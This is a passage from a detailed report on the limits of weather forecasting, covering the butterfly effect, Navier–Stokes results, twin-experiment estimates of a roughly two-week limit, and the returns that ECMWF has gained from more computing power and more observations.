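An experiment by Selz and Craig, which Palmer reports, helps explain how both views can be right. With initial errors of the present size, the errors in small features are already close to their maximum size and can barely grow, so large-scale errors dominate. When Selz and Craig divided the initial errors by 1,000, the small features started out nearly correct. In physics-based models, their errors then grew much faster than the large-scale errors and came to dominate. The learned model they tested did not show this rapid growth. Large-scale errors therefore limit forecasts today, but small-scale errors would become the limit if the initial conditions were known far more accurately.

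This also limits what a forecaster can gain by measuring only small features. A dense network of instruments that recorded every gust in one region would add little to a forecast for the following week if estimates of the winds over the ocean upstream were off by 2%.

Other critics, Pielke, Shen and Zeng, argue in *butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer in Physics Today, that a butterfly's flap cannot cause a tornado because the air's internal friction quickly damps motion at such tiny scales. They may well be right about this, but Lorenz's argument doesn't depend on butterflies. The atmosphere is full of larger eddies that observers miss and that disturb their surroundings before friction can damp them.

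### What mathematicians have proved

The derivation of the finite limit relies on simplifying assumptions about turbulence, so it doesn't prove that the limit follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a fluid with viscosity, or internal friction.

Mathematicians have shown that the strict butterfly effect is false for two-dimensional flow. Leung and colleagues explain that the error at any moment up to a time t is at most L(t) times the initial error, where L(t) is finite. A forecast will therefore succeed up to time t if the initial error is smaller than the tolerable error divided by L(t). This holds for any t and any spectrum, which seems to contradict Lorenz.

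Leung and colleagues resolve the contradiction by examining L(t), which grows exponentially with the square of the wind's gradients, added up over space and time. In a flow with a spectrum shallower than k^(−3), the small eddies contribute most to these gradients. Every refinement of the model therefore makes L(t) exponentially larger, while confining the initial error to smaller features reduces that error only by a power of their size. The bound soon becomes useless. It would stop worsening only once the model resolved the smallest eddies, which viscosity smooths out, and atmospheric models are at least seven or eight powers of ten away from resolving them.

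In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Palmer, Döring and Seregin made the corresponding distinction for three-dimensional flow. They considered it an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations have the strict property. But they found support for it "in an asymptotic sense" from idealised simulations and operational forecasts, meaning that it holds for errors much smaller than the weather of interest but much larger than the smallest eddies. They also found that the effect is intermittent, so forecasters can sometimes tell in advance when it will be strong.

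Palmer later connected the strict question with a famous prize problem, since settled, on whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) reports that the proof requires an external force so contrived that nothing like it occurs in nature. Two months later, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that a singularity can form without an external force. Terence Tao announced their result, which comes with a computer-checked proof, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

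As long as a flow stays smooth, a standard inequality limits how fast two solutions can separate, much as in two dimensions. A small enough initial error therefore permits an accurate forecast throughout that time. After a singularity forms, this argument no longer rules out the strict butterfly effect, though a singularity does not by itself prove that the effect occurs.

Other results come closer to what Lorenz described because they concern flows with more than one possible future. Albritton, Brué and Colombo showed in *Non-uniqueness of Leray solutions of the forced Navier-Stokes equations* (2021) that a fluid starting at rest can develop in two different ways under the same force. *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) gives a computer-assisted proof that a flow can have infinitely many futures even without a force.

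Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Viscous Cascade Construction of Nonunique Leray–Hopf Solutions*, found a mechanism that resembles Lorenz's spread of error from small scales to large ones. Their starting state is an endless nest of swirls, each smaller than the last by a fixed ratio. A disturbance grows in one swirl and disturbs the next larger one. The initial disturbance can be placed in ever smaller swirls, with its energy shrinking to zero, and still make a definite difference at a fixed larger scale by a fixed later time. In the limit, flows that start in exactly the same state become different.

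However, the starting state in this construction is not smooth at the centre of the nest, where the swirls become infinitely small. No one has proved that ordinary smooth turbulence behaves like this, or that the atmosphere produces singularities. The asymptotic version of the butterfly effect has no general proof either. The evidence for it comes from turbulence theory and simulations, and in both, small-scale errors grow rapidly.

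Weather forecasting depends on the asymptotic version. Suppose the strict effect is false for the real atmosphere, and errors in its smallest eddies double at a steady rate, say once per second. The logarithmic formula would then apply again, and there would be no finite limit. But each extra day of forecast would require halving the initial error 86,400 times, once for every second in the day, which means dividing it by a number with about 26,000 digits.

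## How far today's forecasts are from the limit

The distance to the limit is the difference between practical and intrinsic predictability. Practical predictability is how far ahead forecasters can predict with present models and initial conditions, and they measure it by comparing their forecasts with the actual weather. Intrinsic predictability is how far ahead they could predict with a near-perfect model and almost no initial error. Researchers can't measure it directly because they can't run the real atmosphere twice from almost the same starting conditions, so they run a model twice instead.

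In these identical-twin experiments, researchers run the same model twice from almost the same state, for example with temperatures that differ by about a hundredth of a degree. One run represents the real weather, and the other is the forecast. Because the model is the same, there is no model error, and every later difference grows from the difference at the start. Researchers measure how long the runs take to become as different as two states picked at random from the same season. By then the error has saturated, and one run is useless as a forecast of the other.

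Researchers can also start the second run with an error as large as that of a real analysis. The resulting horizon is how far ahead a perfect model could forecast from today's initial conditions. Comparing it with the horizon for a tiny error shows how much forecasters could gain from better initial conditions alone.

### Where the two-week figure came from

The two-week limit predates most of the evidence for it. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. In an early model of the global atmosphere, small errors doubled in about five days, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) attributes the model to Mintz and Arakawa.

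An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks. At that rate, halving the initial error would have extended the forecast by another five days. The 1966 figure of two weeks was therefore closer to a practical limit for a particular size of initial error than to an intrinsic limit.

Meteorologists nevertheless usually credit the two-week limit to Lorenz's 1969 paper. This is understandable, because Lorenz's model of errors spreading between scales also gave a figure slightly above two weeks. Shen and colleagues objected to this attribution in a series of papers from 2022 to 2024. According to Vonich and Hakim, their objection is that the 1969 model illustrates chaos well but cannot be used to estimate the atmosphere's limit, because it leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts that give highs and lows their energy. Lorenz later acknowledged the problem.

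In *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024), Shen and colleagues compare three approaches from the 1960s. One used global models. Another searched weather records for analogues, which are pairs of days with similar weather, and measured how quickly they diverged. The third was Lorenz's system of 21 equations for errors at different scales. In a summary of the paper, Shen treats the two-week limit as a hypothesis and leaves open the possibility of useful forecasts beyond it.

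Shen and colleagues are right about the history, and their objection to the 1969 model is a good reason not to take its number literally. But it does little to weaken the two-week figure today, because later estimates come from far more realistic models. Those models also give a doubling time much shorter than five days. *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) reports that estimates of the doubling time fell as models improved and settled at 1.2 to 1.7 days. At a day and a half per doubling, an error grows sevenfold in 4.2 days. Modern estimates of the limit still come out near two weeks partly by coincidence, because they combine much faster error growth with much smaller initial errors.

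### Twin experiments with modern models

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), ran ECMWF's 9-kilometre model for 20 days from six start dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made ten forecasts whose starting states differed by as much as the estimated uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis, then ten more with differences a tenth as large.

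With present-day initial errors, the forecasts took 10 to 12 days to become as far apart as randomly chosen weather states. With errors a tenth as large, they took 14 to 15 days. The anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height fell to 0.6 after about 10 days with present-day errors and after 13 to 15 days with the smaller ones. The smaller errors took three to four days to reach the size of today's initial errors and then grew in much the same way, so reducing the initial error mostly delayed the loss of skill by those three to four days.

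One set of forecasts from 24 December 2015 shows how complete the loss is. Fifteen days later, most of northern Europe was more than 5 °C colder than normal. One of the forecasts with reduced errors predicted slightly above-normal temperatures there and extreme cold over most of the contiguous United States, where the actual weather was normal to slightly warm. That forecast differed from the unperturbed forecast about as much as the unperturbed forecast differed from the real weather.

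Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a US model on a 3-kilometre grid, fine enough to compute large thunderstorms directly. Errors grew at about the same rate as in ECMWF's model, which is useful support. But the model needed so much computing power that they could do only one pair of ten-day runs, which ended before the errors could saturate at the largest scales.

Judt used a different model with a 4-kilometre grid and about 37 million cells at each level. In each pair of runs, temperatures at the start of the second differed randomly from those in the first, typically by 0.01 °C, which is far smaller than any real measurement error. During the first 12 hours, errors grew mainly in thunderstorms near the equator and along fronts, at first doubling in less than an hour. By day 5 they had spread through the whole troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where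 most weather occurs. Between days 3 and 10, errors in 500 hPa height doubled about every 1.8 days.

The errors saturated on day 17. Only one of the three pairs ran long enough to reach saturation, so Judt warns against taking this number too literally and prefers a range of two to three weeks. Day 17 may also be slightly too early. Judt calculated the saturation level from a reanalysis with a grid of about 80 kilometres, which misses some of the natural variation in small features and so makes the level too low.

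In 2019, Selz also arrived at about 17 days, with a method that needed less computing power because it did not compute thunderstorms directly. Selz replaced the ordinary parameterization with a formula that draws storms at random within the range that a grid cell's average conditions allow. Five runs that differed only in their random numbers then diverged. Selz did this for 12 start dates spread over a year. The errors reached the size of ECMWF's analysis errors after about 3.5 days, which suggests that perfect initial conditions would extend forecasts by about that much.

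In *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) used the same kind of random storms in a model with a 40-kilometre grid, again for 12 start dates. They ran five forecasts for each date with initial errors at 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of their present size, to find out when reducing the errors further stops improving the forecasts.

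The estimates from these experiments look further apart than they are, because the researchers stopped the clock at different error levels.

| Experiment | Start dates used for the limit | Error level that marks the limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 | Saturation | 14–15 days |
| Judt | 1 | Saturation | About 17 days |
| Selz | 12 | 80% of saturation | About 17 days |
| Selz and colleagues | 12 | 50% of saturation | About 13 days |

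The gain from better initial conditions depends less on the choice of threshold, because both horizons in a comparison use the same one. All three experimental estimates of the gain are between three and five days.

### What smaller initial errors would gain

The table compares the gains in the simulations with those from a fixed doubling time of a day and a half, the figure Simmons and Hollingsworth found. The two roughly agree at first and then diverge widely.

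| Cut in today's initial error | Gain with a fixed doubling time of 1.5 days | Gain in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 days | About 1 day (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 50% | 1.5 days | About 2 days (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 90% | 5 days | 3–5 days (Zhang and colleagues), 4–5 days (Selz and colleagues) |
| 99.9% | 15 days | Little more than with a 90% cut (Selz and colleagues) |

Zhang and colleagues read their gains for the 20% and 50% cuts from graphs, so a difference of half a day means little. Going from a 90% cut to the 99.9% cut in the last row divides the error by another hundred, which would add ten days if the doubling time stayed fixed. In the simulations it added almost nothing, because once errors are around a tenth of today's, their rapid growth in thunderstorms takes over from their slower growth in the large-scale winds.

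Zhang and colleagues describe this with an equation adapted from one that Lorenz proposed in 1982:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the mean squared error as a fraction of its maximum. The term aε makes existing errors grow in proportion to their size, as they do in highs and lows. The constant b represents the new error that thunderstorms and other small features continually add, and the factor 1 − ε slows the growth as the error approaches its maximum. Any positive b makes the horizon finite, because errors then appear even if the forecast starts with none.

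Some invented values show how quickly the gains from reducing the initial error shrink. Suppose a is 0.5 per day, b is 0.001 per day, and today's initial error gives ε a starting value of 0.01. The mean squared error then reaches half its maximum after 8.8 days. Halving the initial error, which cuts the starting ε to a quarter, extends this to 10.8 days. Cutting the initial error to a tenth extends it to 12.3 days, and removing it altogether adds only about two more hours, for a total of 12.4 days.

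Zhang and colleagues fitted curves of the same shape to their simulations, and they expect cuts beyond the tenfold one to gain perhaps only hours or minutes. In their winter forecasts, a was larger and b smaller than in summer, which fits winter's stronger temperature contrasts and summer's more frequent thunderstorms. The limit was about two weeks in both seasons.

Judt makes a similar point with two imaginary observing systems. One measures everything down to the smallest features, with only slight random noise. The other accurately captures only highs, lows and fronts, and nothing smaller. Judt estimates that the first system, which seems far out of reach today, would extend the global forecast by at most two days compared with the second.

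### About one more week

Craig and Selz estimate that forecasts could still gain about a week. In a 2025 talk at ECMWF, Craig gave three horizons for predicting the large-scale flow in the mid-latitudes: 7 days for ECMWF's actual forecasts, 8.5 days for a perfect model with today's initial conditions, and 13 days for the intrinsic limit. Each horizon ends when the error energy reaches half its maximum, which Craig treats as roughly equivalent to an anomaly correlation of 0.6.

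On these figures, a perfect model would extend forecasts by a day and a half, and better initial conditions would add another four and a half days. Craig therefore sees initial conditions as the main route to longer forecasts, and expects about four days to come from better data assimilation. But the split probably understates the value of better models, because the gain from initial conditions includes what better models contribute to the analysis.

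Zhang and colleagues put present skill higher, at about 10 days, and so estimate slightly less room for improvement. Under both estimates, today's forecasts reach between half and three quarters of the intrinsic limit, depending on the threshold.

A gain of four or five days would take 40 to 50 years at the historical rate of one day per decade. *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim, Vonich and Snyder, 2025) reports that Selz and colleagues reached the same figure. Another rough calculation gives a similar result. Errors in one-day forecasts fell by about 60% between 1981 and 2001, and at that pace a 90% cut would take 50 years. But a steady pace is a strong assumption, because the last part of the cut requires measuring and modelling the atmosphere more precisely than anyone has yet attempted.

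### Regions, heights and sizes

Two weeks is an average for large-scale weather in the mid-latitudes. Smaller features become unpredictable much sooner. When Zhang and colleagues cut initial errors to a tenth in their experiments, errors in wind at 500 hPa still saturated within 3 days for features smaller than 200 kilometres, within 5 days below 400 kilometres and within 10 days below 1,000 kilometres. They expect much shorter limits for rainfall at a given moment.

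The limit is probably longer in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim report that errors in twin experiments level off at about 17 days in the mid-latitudes but only after more than 20 days in the tropics. One likely reason is that the tropics lack the strong temperature contrasts that help errors in highs and lows grow. In Judt's 2018 simulations, errors in the tropics were clearly smaller than elsewhere on day 10, although Judt could not explain what makes them grow once they have spread beyond the thunderstorms.

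Judt found in *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* (2020) that present forecasts are also further from the limit in the tropics. This is partly because most global models still parameterize thunderstorms, so Judt suggests using models that compute them directly. Craig ranked initial conditions ahead of model improvements for the mid-latitudes, but that ranking may not hold near the equator.

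Errors grow even more slowly in the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere. In Judt's longest pair of runs, they had not saturated there by day 20.

Countries in the mid-latitudes share a limit on prediction because forecast errors travel. Zhang and colleagues followed small errors that first appeared in areas of rain and spread around the mid-latitudes within three days. Some moved east with individual weather systems at 10 to 15 metres per second. Others moved at 25 to 30 metres per second, or more than 2,000 kilometres a day, as energy passed from one large atmospheric wave to the next.

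Averages over all features can also make forecasts look less useful than they are. Two of Judt's runs had Typhoon Son-Tinh in almost the same place in the South China Sea on day 7.5, with a very similar shape. But by the usual measures, errors at the scale of a typhoon's internal structure had nearly saturated by day 5. These measures compare the runs point by point, so they count a small displacement of an otherwise well-forecast storm as a large error.

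### The assumption behind every estimate

"We believe we have found that limit," Zhang said in a Penn State press release, putting it at about two weeks on average. According to the paper, however, the estimate assumes that today's models capture the most essential physics, and it could change if errors grow differently in future models.

Žagar and Szunyogh challenged the paper's method, partly because of model error. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that this concern does not apply to the intrinsic limit. They are right by definition, since an intrinsic limit assumes a near-perfect model, but the definition doesn't make the model they used near-perfect. A twin experiment measures how long a model can predict its own simulated weather, and the result holds for the atmosphere only if errors grow the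 same way in both.

Researchers can check this for errors of today's size by comparing how fast errors grow in a model with how fast they grow in actual forecasts. They can't do this for errors a tenth or a thousandth as large, because no analysis is that accurate. Analogues don't help either, since no two days on record are similar enough. The experiments' results are therefore least certain for the rapid early growth of errors in thunderstorms, which sets the limit.

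Judging by past results, more realistic models could shorten the estimated limit. As models improved, the estimated time for errors to double fell from five days to less than two. In the experiments by Selz and colleagues, an ordinary parameterization without random storms lengthened the horizon for very small errors by 5–10%. Zhang and colleagues expect finer models to show errors growing even faster at small scales, which would make their own estimate slightly optimistic. But they also allow that, as Lorenz suggested, processes missing from the models could make the atmosphere more predictable.

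In a later talk, *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability*, Selz, Riemer and Craig report that four learned weather models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, show no limit to predictability when the initial errors become very small. They regard this as a flaw in the models, which fail to reproduce the rapid growth of errors in thunderstorms. Vonich and Hakim, whose hindcasts with GraphCast stayed skilful for more than 30 days, instead treat their results as a challenge to the two-week limit.

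## What more computing power has bought

ECMWF has run its forecasts on supercomputers since it installed a Cray-1 in 1978. According to Hawkins (2025), its present computers are 30 million times as fast as the Cray-1 on ECMWF's own work and 166 million times as fast on the standard benchmark. The figures probably differ because weather models use modern processors poorly. *Exascale Computing and Data Handling* (Govett, Bah and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 finding that most weather and climate models use less than 5% of a processor's peak capability.

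Computing power grew 30-million-fold over 47 years, or about 40-fold per decade. Forecasts have gained lead time at a long-run rate of one day per decade, so each extra day has come with about 40 times as much computing power. The computing power's share of that gain is harder to determine, because satellites and forecasting methods improved over the same years.

### The cost of a finer grid

Suppose modellers halve the horizontal spacing of a grid. Four columns replace each old one. Air also crosses a smaller cell sooner, so the model has to take time steps half as long, and twice as many of them. The work rises eightfold, or sixteenfold if the modellers also double the number of levels:

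work ∝ levels / spacing³

ECMWF moved from a 40-kilometre grid in November 2000 to a 9-kilometre grid in March 2016. By this rule, the finer grid required about 88 times the work (40/9 cubed), not counting any added vertical levels. The actual settings come from Untch and colleagues (*Towards a global meso-scale model*, 2006), Miller and colleagues (*Increased resolution in the ECMWF deterministic and ensemble prediction systems*, 2010), and Malardel, Wedi and colleagues (*A new grid for the IFS*, 2016).

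| Grid spacing | 40 km | 25 km | 16 km | 9 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year introduced | 2000 | 2006 | 2010 | 2016 |
| Columns | 348,528 | 843,490 | 2,140,704 | 6,599,680 |
| Levels | 60 | 91 | 91 | 137 |
| Time step | 15 min | 12 min | 10 min | About 7 min |

The number of columns grew 19-fold, as the rule predicts, but the number of time steps only about doubled, instead of growing 4.4-fold. ECMWF's model can take longer steps than the rule assumes because it calculates where each parcel of air came from, which keeps it stable even when air crosses more than one cell in a step. The amount of computation therefore rose only about 40-fold, or about 90-fold including the added levels.

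Better methods also reduced computing time in other ways. For the 2016 upgrade, ECMWF rearranged the grid to have about 6.5 million points at each level instead of 8.5 million. Malardel and colleagues report that this saved 22% of the computing time.

Going by the long-run trend, forecasts gained about a day and a half between 2000 and 2016. Even if the finer grid produced all of that gain, each extra day would have taken about 20 times as much computation, based on the rule's estimate of an 88-fold increase overall.

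Many forecasters now want global models with a spacing of 1 to 3 kilometres, which can compute large thunderstorms directly. Going from 9 kilometres to 1 would take 729 times the computation by the rule. At ECMWF's past rate of growth, that increase would take about 18 years. It may take longer, because individual processors stopped getting much faster around 2005 and most growth since then has come from using more of them, which requires more money and electricity. ECMWF's computers already use 32 times as much electricity as they did in 1978. In the lower of two projections by Hawkins, computing power grows only about tenfold per decade until 2075, which would put the 1-kilometre grid almost 30 years away.

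### Other uses of the computer

ECMWF uses only part of its computer to produce the daily forecast. Treiber (2024) reports in *ECMWF Site Update* that a quarter of the capacity goes to time-critical forecasting and the testing just before an upgrade, a quarter goes to the member states, and ECMWF's researchers use the remaining half to develop the forecasting system.

The daily forecast has also grown in ways other than a finer grid. Around 1980, ECMWF ran one forecast at a time on a 210-kilometre grid with 15 vertical levels. It now runs an ensemble of 50 perturbed forecasts and one unperturbed forecast, all at about 9 kilometres. The rule gives a rough idea of how the 30-million-fold increase in computing power was used.

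| Change since about 1980 | Increase in work |
|---|---|
| Grid spacing from 210 to 9 km | 12,700 times |
| Levels from 15 to 137 | 9 times |
| Forecasts from 1 to 51 | 51 times |
| All three together | About 6 million times |

This leaves a factor of about five for everything else, including data assimilation and more detailed modelling of physical processes. The actual factor is larger, because the time step has shrunk less than the rule assumes.

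Ensembles in particular can quickly use up the extra power of a new computer. In January 2020, ECMWF signed an €80 million contract for a machine with five times the sustained performance of its existing one (Muir, 2020). It planned to use the machine partly to refine the ensemble's grid from 18 to 10 kilometres. By the rule, that takes 5.8 times the computation, so this change alone could have used up the whole increase.

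Representing processes in more detail also takes more computing power. The 2010 upgrade gave the model a finer description of ocean waves, which exchange momentum with the wind, and the wave calculations rose from about 6% to 11% of the forecast's total computation.

With more computing power, data assimilation can use more of the existing observations. A coarse model flattens mountains and blurs coastlines, so the assimilation system rejects more measurements taken near the ground. When ECMWF refined its grid in 2010, it could use 1.5% more balloon temperature readings near the surface in the northern hemisphere and 2% more in the tropics.

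Extra computation does not always improve forecasts. During the same upgrade, ECMWF tried refining the resolution of the last stage of 4D-Var from about 80 to 50 kilometres. The forecasts did not improve as expected because of problems with the new estimates of the size of errors in the first-guess forecast. Miller and colleagues report that ECMWF kept the coarser version while it looked for a solution.

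### Does computing power explain the improvement?

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of computing power. It compares the capacity of NOAA's computers with the average error of its forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperature. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while computing power grew by about 50% a year.

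Their regression for three-day forecasts, based on 22 observations, is

error in °F = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(computing power in gigaflops)

A gigaflop here is a billion arithmetic operations per second. Each tenfold increase in computing power goes with a fall in forecast error of a third of a degree Fahrenheit, or about 0.2 °C. The fall is similar for forecasts four to seven days ahead, at 0.30 to 0.36 °F. Across these lead times, computing power accounts for 73–94% of the variation in error. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power, together with the algorithms needed to use it, is responsible for the vast majority of the improvement.

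The equation cannot hold indefinitely, because another billionfold increase or so in computing power would bring the error to zero. A power law, in which each tenfold increase cuts the three-day error by about 8%, fits the past almost as well, accounting for 92% of the variation compared with 94% for the equation. But halving the error of 3.0 °F would take about 35,000 times the computing power according to the equation and about 300 million times according to the power law.

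The share of 73–94% is also weaker evidence than it seems. NOAA's computing power grew so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in its logarithm. Plotting forecast error against the logarithm of computing power is therefore almost the same as plotting it against the year. Anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as satellite data or data assimilation, would fit the errors nearly as well.

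Thompson and colleagues recognised this problem and also tested whether errors fell more between observations when computing power grew more. For three-day forecasts, the link was statistically significant but accounted for only 37% of the variation. For four to seven days ahead, there was no significant link. The test could easily miss a real effect, because it used about 20 observations and modellers may need years to make full use of a new computer. Still, the main regression has little support beyond day 3.

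Their case for causation rests mostly on other evidence. Forecasting centres test in advance whether more computing would help, for example by letting a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two. The owners of such computers have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, presumably because they expected better results. These are good reasons to believe computing power improves forecasts, but they don't show that it produced 94% of the improvement, or even half.

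### Experiments that change only the grid

A cleaner test is to run the same model for the same dates on different grids. *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error* (Buizza, 2010) did this with ECMWF's model for 90 days in the winter of 2007–08, using grid spacings from 210 to 25 kilometres. Each day's forecasts all started from the same analysis, interpolated to each grid.

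Refining the grid from 210 to 50 kilometres took about 50 times the computing power. The error in 500 hPa height over the northern hemisphere then took 4.4 days to reach a quarter of its maximum, instead of 3.5. The time to reach half the maximum rose by only 0.4 days, and at longer range the benefit disappeared. Most of the improvement came from refining the grid to 80 kilometres, and refining it further added little.

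Buizza then scored the forecasts against the 25-kilometre model's own forecast instead of the real weather. In forecasts with no added errors, the grid was then almost the only source of error, and the same refinement gained 3.0 days. Adding realistic starting errors and random errors in the model's physics reduced the gain to 0.8 days. A finer grid therefore helps much more when the other errors are small.

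These experiments probably understate what computing power contributes, because they leave out the benefit of a finer grid in data assimilation. Refining the forecast grid from 125 to 80 kilometres gained about 0.3 days in this study. An earlier study found a gain of about half a day when ECMWF also refined the grid used for data assimilation.

Operational upgrades include that benefit but usually bring other changes too. Hólm, Forbes and colleagues, in *New model cycle brings higher resolution*, found that the 2016 move from 16 to 9 kilometres cut most upper-air errors by 2–3%. The move added about two hours to the lead time at which the single forecast's anomaly correlation falls to 0.8. On the long-run trend, forecasts gain that much in ten months. The finer grid needed more than four times as much computation for each forecast. The ensemble gained up to eight hours after the 2010 upgrade.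 Even if the 2006 upgrade added as much as the 2010 one, the three steps from 40 to 9 kilometres would explain less than half of the day and a half that forecasts gained in those years.

Forecasts of local weather benefit more. Hólm and colleagues report that the 2016 grid represents coastlines and mountains better and improved forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind near the ground. Ensemble forecasts of surface temperature over Europe gained more than 12 hours, mostly through smaller errors in coastal areas. Part of that gain came from another change in the same upgrade, which reduced coastal errors by updating the heating and cooling of the surface by radiation at every time step. In tests before the 2006 upgrade, the finer model also gave a better position and intensity for Hurricane Katrina, both 36 and 72 hours before it reached Louisiana. Such improvements barely show in an average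 over the large-scale flow of a whole hemisphere.

The contribution of computing power also has a rough upper limit. In the comparison by Thorpe and colleagues, ECMWF gained 7.5 points of anomaly correlation per decade, about 6 of them from changes to the model and data assimilation. Extra computing power can explain at most those 6 points, or about 80% of the total, which also include the effects of better physics and data assimilation methods. Källén and Magnusson credit most of the long-run gain to model improvements, which likewise combine finer grids with better physics.

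Much of the progress probably required computing power, since a better method is of little use if it takes too long to run. But this evidence suggests that finer grids alone produced less than half of the gain since 2000 in forecasting the large-scale flow.

### Costly grids and growing errors

Extra computing power becomes less and less effective because finer grids take much more computation and forecast errors grow over time. If a model's error shrinks in proportion to its grid spacing, halving the error takes eight times the computation. In a chaotic system, each halving adds only a fixed amount of lead time.

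The table compares weather, which is chaotic, with a system whose error grows by the same amount every day, like a clock that runs slow. Halving the clock's daily loss doubles the time until it is a minute off. The table assumes that both forecasts are useful for seven days at first and that halving the error takes eight times the computing in both cases. In the chaotic case, it assumes that errors double every day and a half.

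| Computing power | Horizon with steady error growth, as in the clock | Horizon with chaotic error growth |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 7 days | 7 days |
| 10 times | 15 days | 8.7 days |
| 1,000 times | 70 days | 12 days |
| 1 million times | 700 days | 17 days |

The grid needs the same computing power in both columns, so chaos accounts for the whole difference. The chaotic column also overstates the gains, because its figures are based on the assumptions that more computing power reduces every error, including those in the observations, and that small errors never grow faster than large ones. In the twin experiments, errors in thunderstorms end the gains at around two weeks.

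Thompson and colleagues measured errors at fixed lead times, so their results are mainly evidence about the first cause. If errors double every day and a half, an initial error quadruples in three days, however fast the computer is. Chaos makes the three-day error larger, but it does not explain why each further reduction takes so much more computing power. They found the same pattern in chess, where a program knows the starting position exactly. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of about 242 points in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. Logarithmic returns to computing power are therefore not, by themselves, a sign of chaos.

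Better methods can reduce the computing that a forecast grid requires. ECMWF has done this with longer time steps and fewer grid points, and learned weather models need only a fraction of the computing to run. Chaos limits forecasts whatever the method. If two states of the atmosphere both fit all the available observations but lead to different weather ten days later, no calculation can determine which weather will occur. A forecaster can only give the odds or obtain better observations.

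Craig estimates that a perfect model would extend mid-latitude forecasts by a day and a half, which is a rough guide to what unlimited computing power could achieve. Computing power alone would not produce a perfect model, because some of the physics is poorly understood, but it could also improve the initial conditions by extracting more information from existing observations. Further improvement would require better measurements.

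## What more and better observations have bought

The other way to improve a forecast's starting point is to measure the atmosphere better. *The ERA5 global reanalysis from 1940 to 2022* (Soci and colleagues, 2024) reports that ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis draws on 17,000 observations a day for 1940 and 25 million a day by 2022. This growth greatly improved forecasts for the southern hemisphere. In the north, where balloons and weather stations already covered much of the land, the extra data since 2000 have probably added only a few hours of lead time per decade.

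### Why each extra reading adds less

In the invented example from the start of this report, a short forecast gave a temperature with a typical error of 1 °C, and an instrument read it with a typical error of 2 °C. Suppose n such instruments read the same temperature. If their errors are independent, the error a of the best estimate follows from

1/a² = 1/1² + n/2²

Once there are many readings, halving the error of the estimate takes about four times as many. Extra readings from real instruments reduce the error less than this, because the instruments' errors are often correlated. Two sensors with the same calibration fault, for example, are wrong in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't remove the error. The table shows the error of the estimate when every pair of instruments has an error correlation of 0.25.

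| Readings | Independent errors | Correlated errors, weighted correctly | Correlated errors, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 °C | 0.89 °C | 0.89 °C |
| 4 | 0.71 °C | 0.80 °C | 0.83 °C |
| 16 | 0.45 °C | 0.74 °C | 0.89 °C |
| 100 | 0.20 °C | 0.71 °C | 0.98 °C |

When the readings have correlated errors, the error in the combined estimate cannot fall below 0.71 °C, however many readings are used. If the system wrongly treats the errors as independent, it gives the readings too much weight, and its estimate from a hundred readings is hardly more accurate than the forecast alone. Forecasting centres therefore have to estimate the correlations as well as the errors. ERA5 does this for satellite instruments that measure infrared radiation at many wavelengths (Hersbach et al., 2020).

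New readings also overlap with information already in the forecasting system. Simmons and Hollingsworth estimated that by 2001 the error of ECMWF's analysis of 500 hPa height was well below 10 metres, the typical error of a balloon measurement. A single balloon reading was by then less accurate than the estimate it helped to correct. It still added information, but much less than it would have added to a poor first guess.

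Readings are also hard to turn into the temperatures, winds and humidities that the model needs. Most satellite instruments measure radiation from a deep layer of air, and quite different vertical temperature profiles can produce almost the same radiation. Taking more readings of the same kind won't distinguish those profiles. The instruments also have systematic errors, which the forecasting system estimates by comparing their readings with the model and with other data.

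That comparison can go wrong when the model is biased too. In ERA5, the model was too cold in the lower stratosphere, and for the years 2000 to 2006 the system treated part of the mismatch as satellite error and adjusted the satellite readings towards the model. *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF* (Bell, 2026) puts the size of the problem at 0.4 °C, and ECMWF had to produce a corrected version for those years.

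The bias shrank in 2006, when many more radio-occultation measurements became available. In radio occultation, a satellite receives signals that GPS and other navigation satellites have sent through the atmosphere. The air bends the signals more or less depending on its temperature, pressure and humidity, so each pass yields a vertical profile. The method relies on accurate timing, needs no bias correction, and picks up fine vertical detail that the radiation measurements miss. A few of these profiles can therefore be more useful than many additional radiation readings.

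### One system, eight decades of weather

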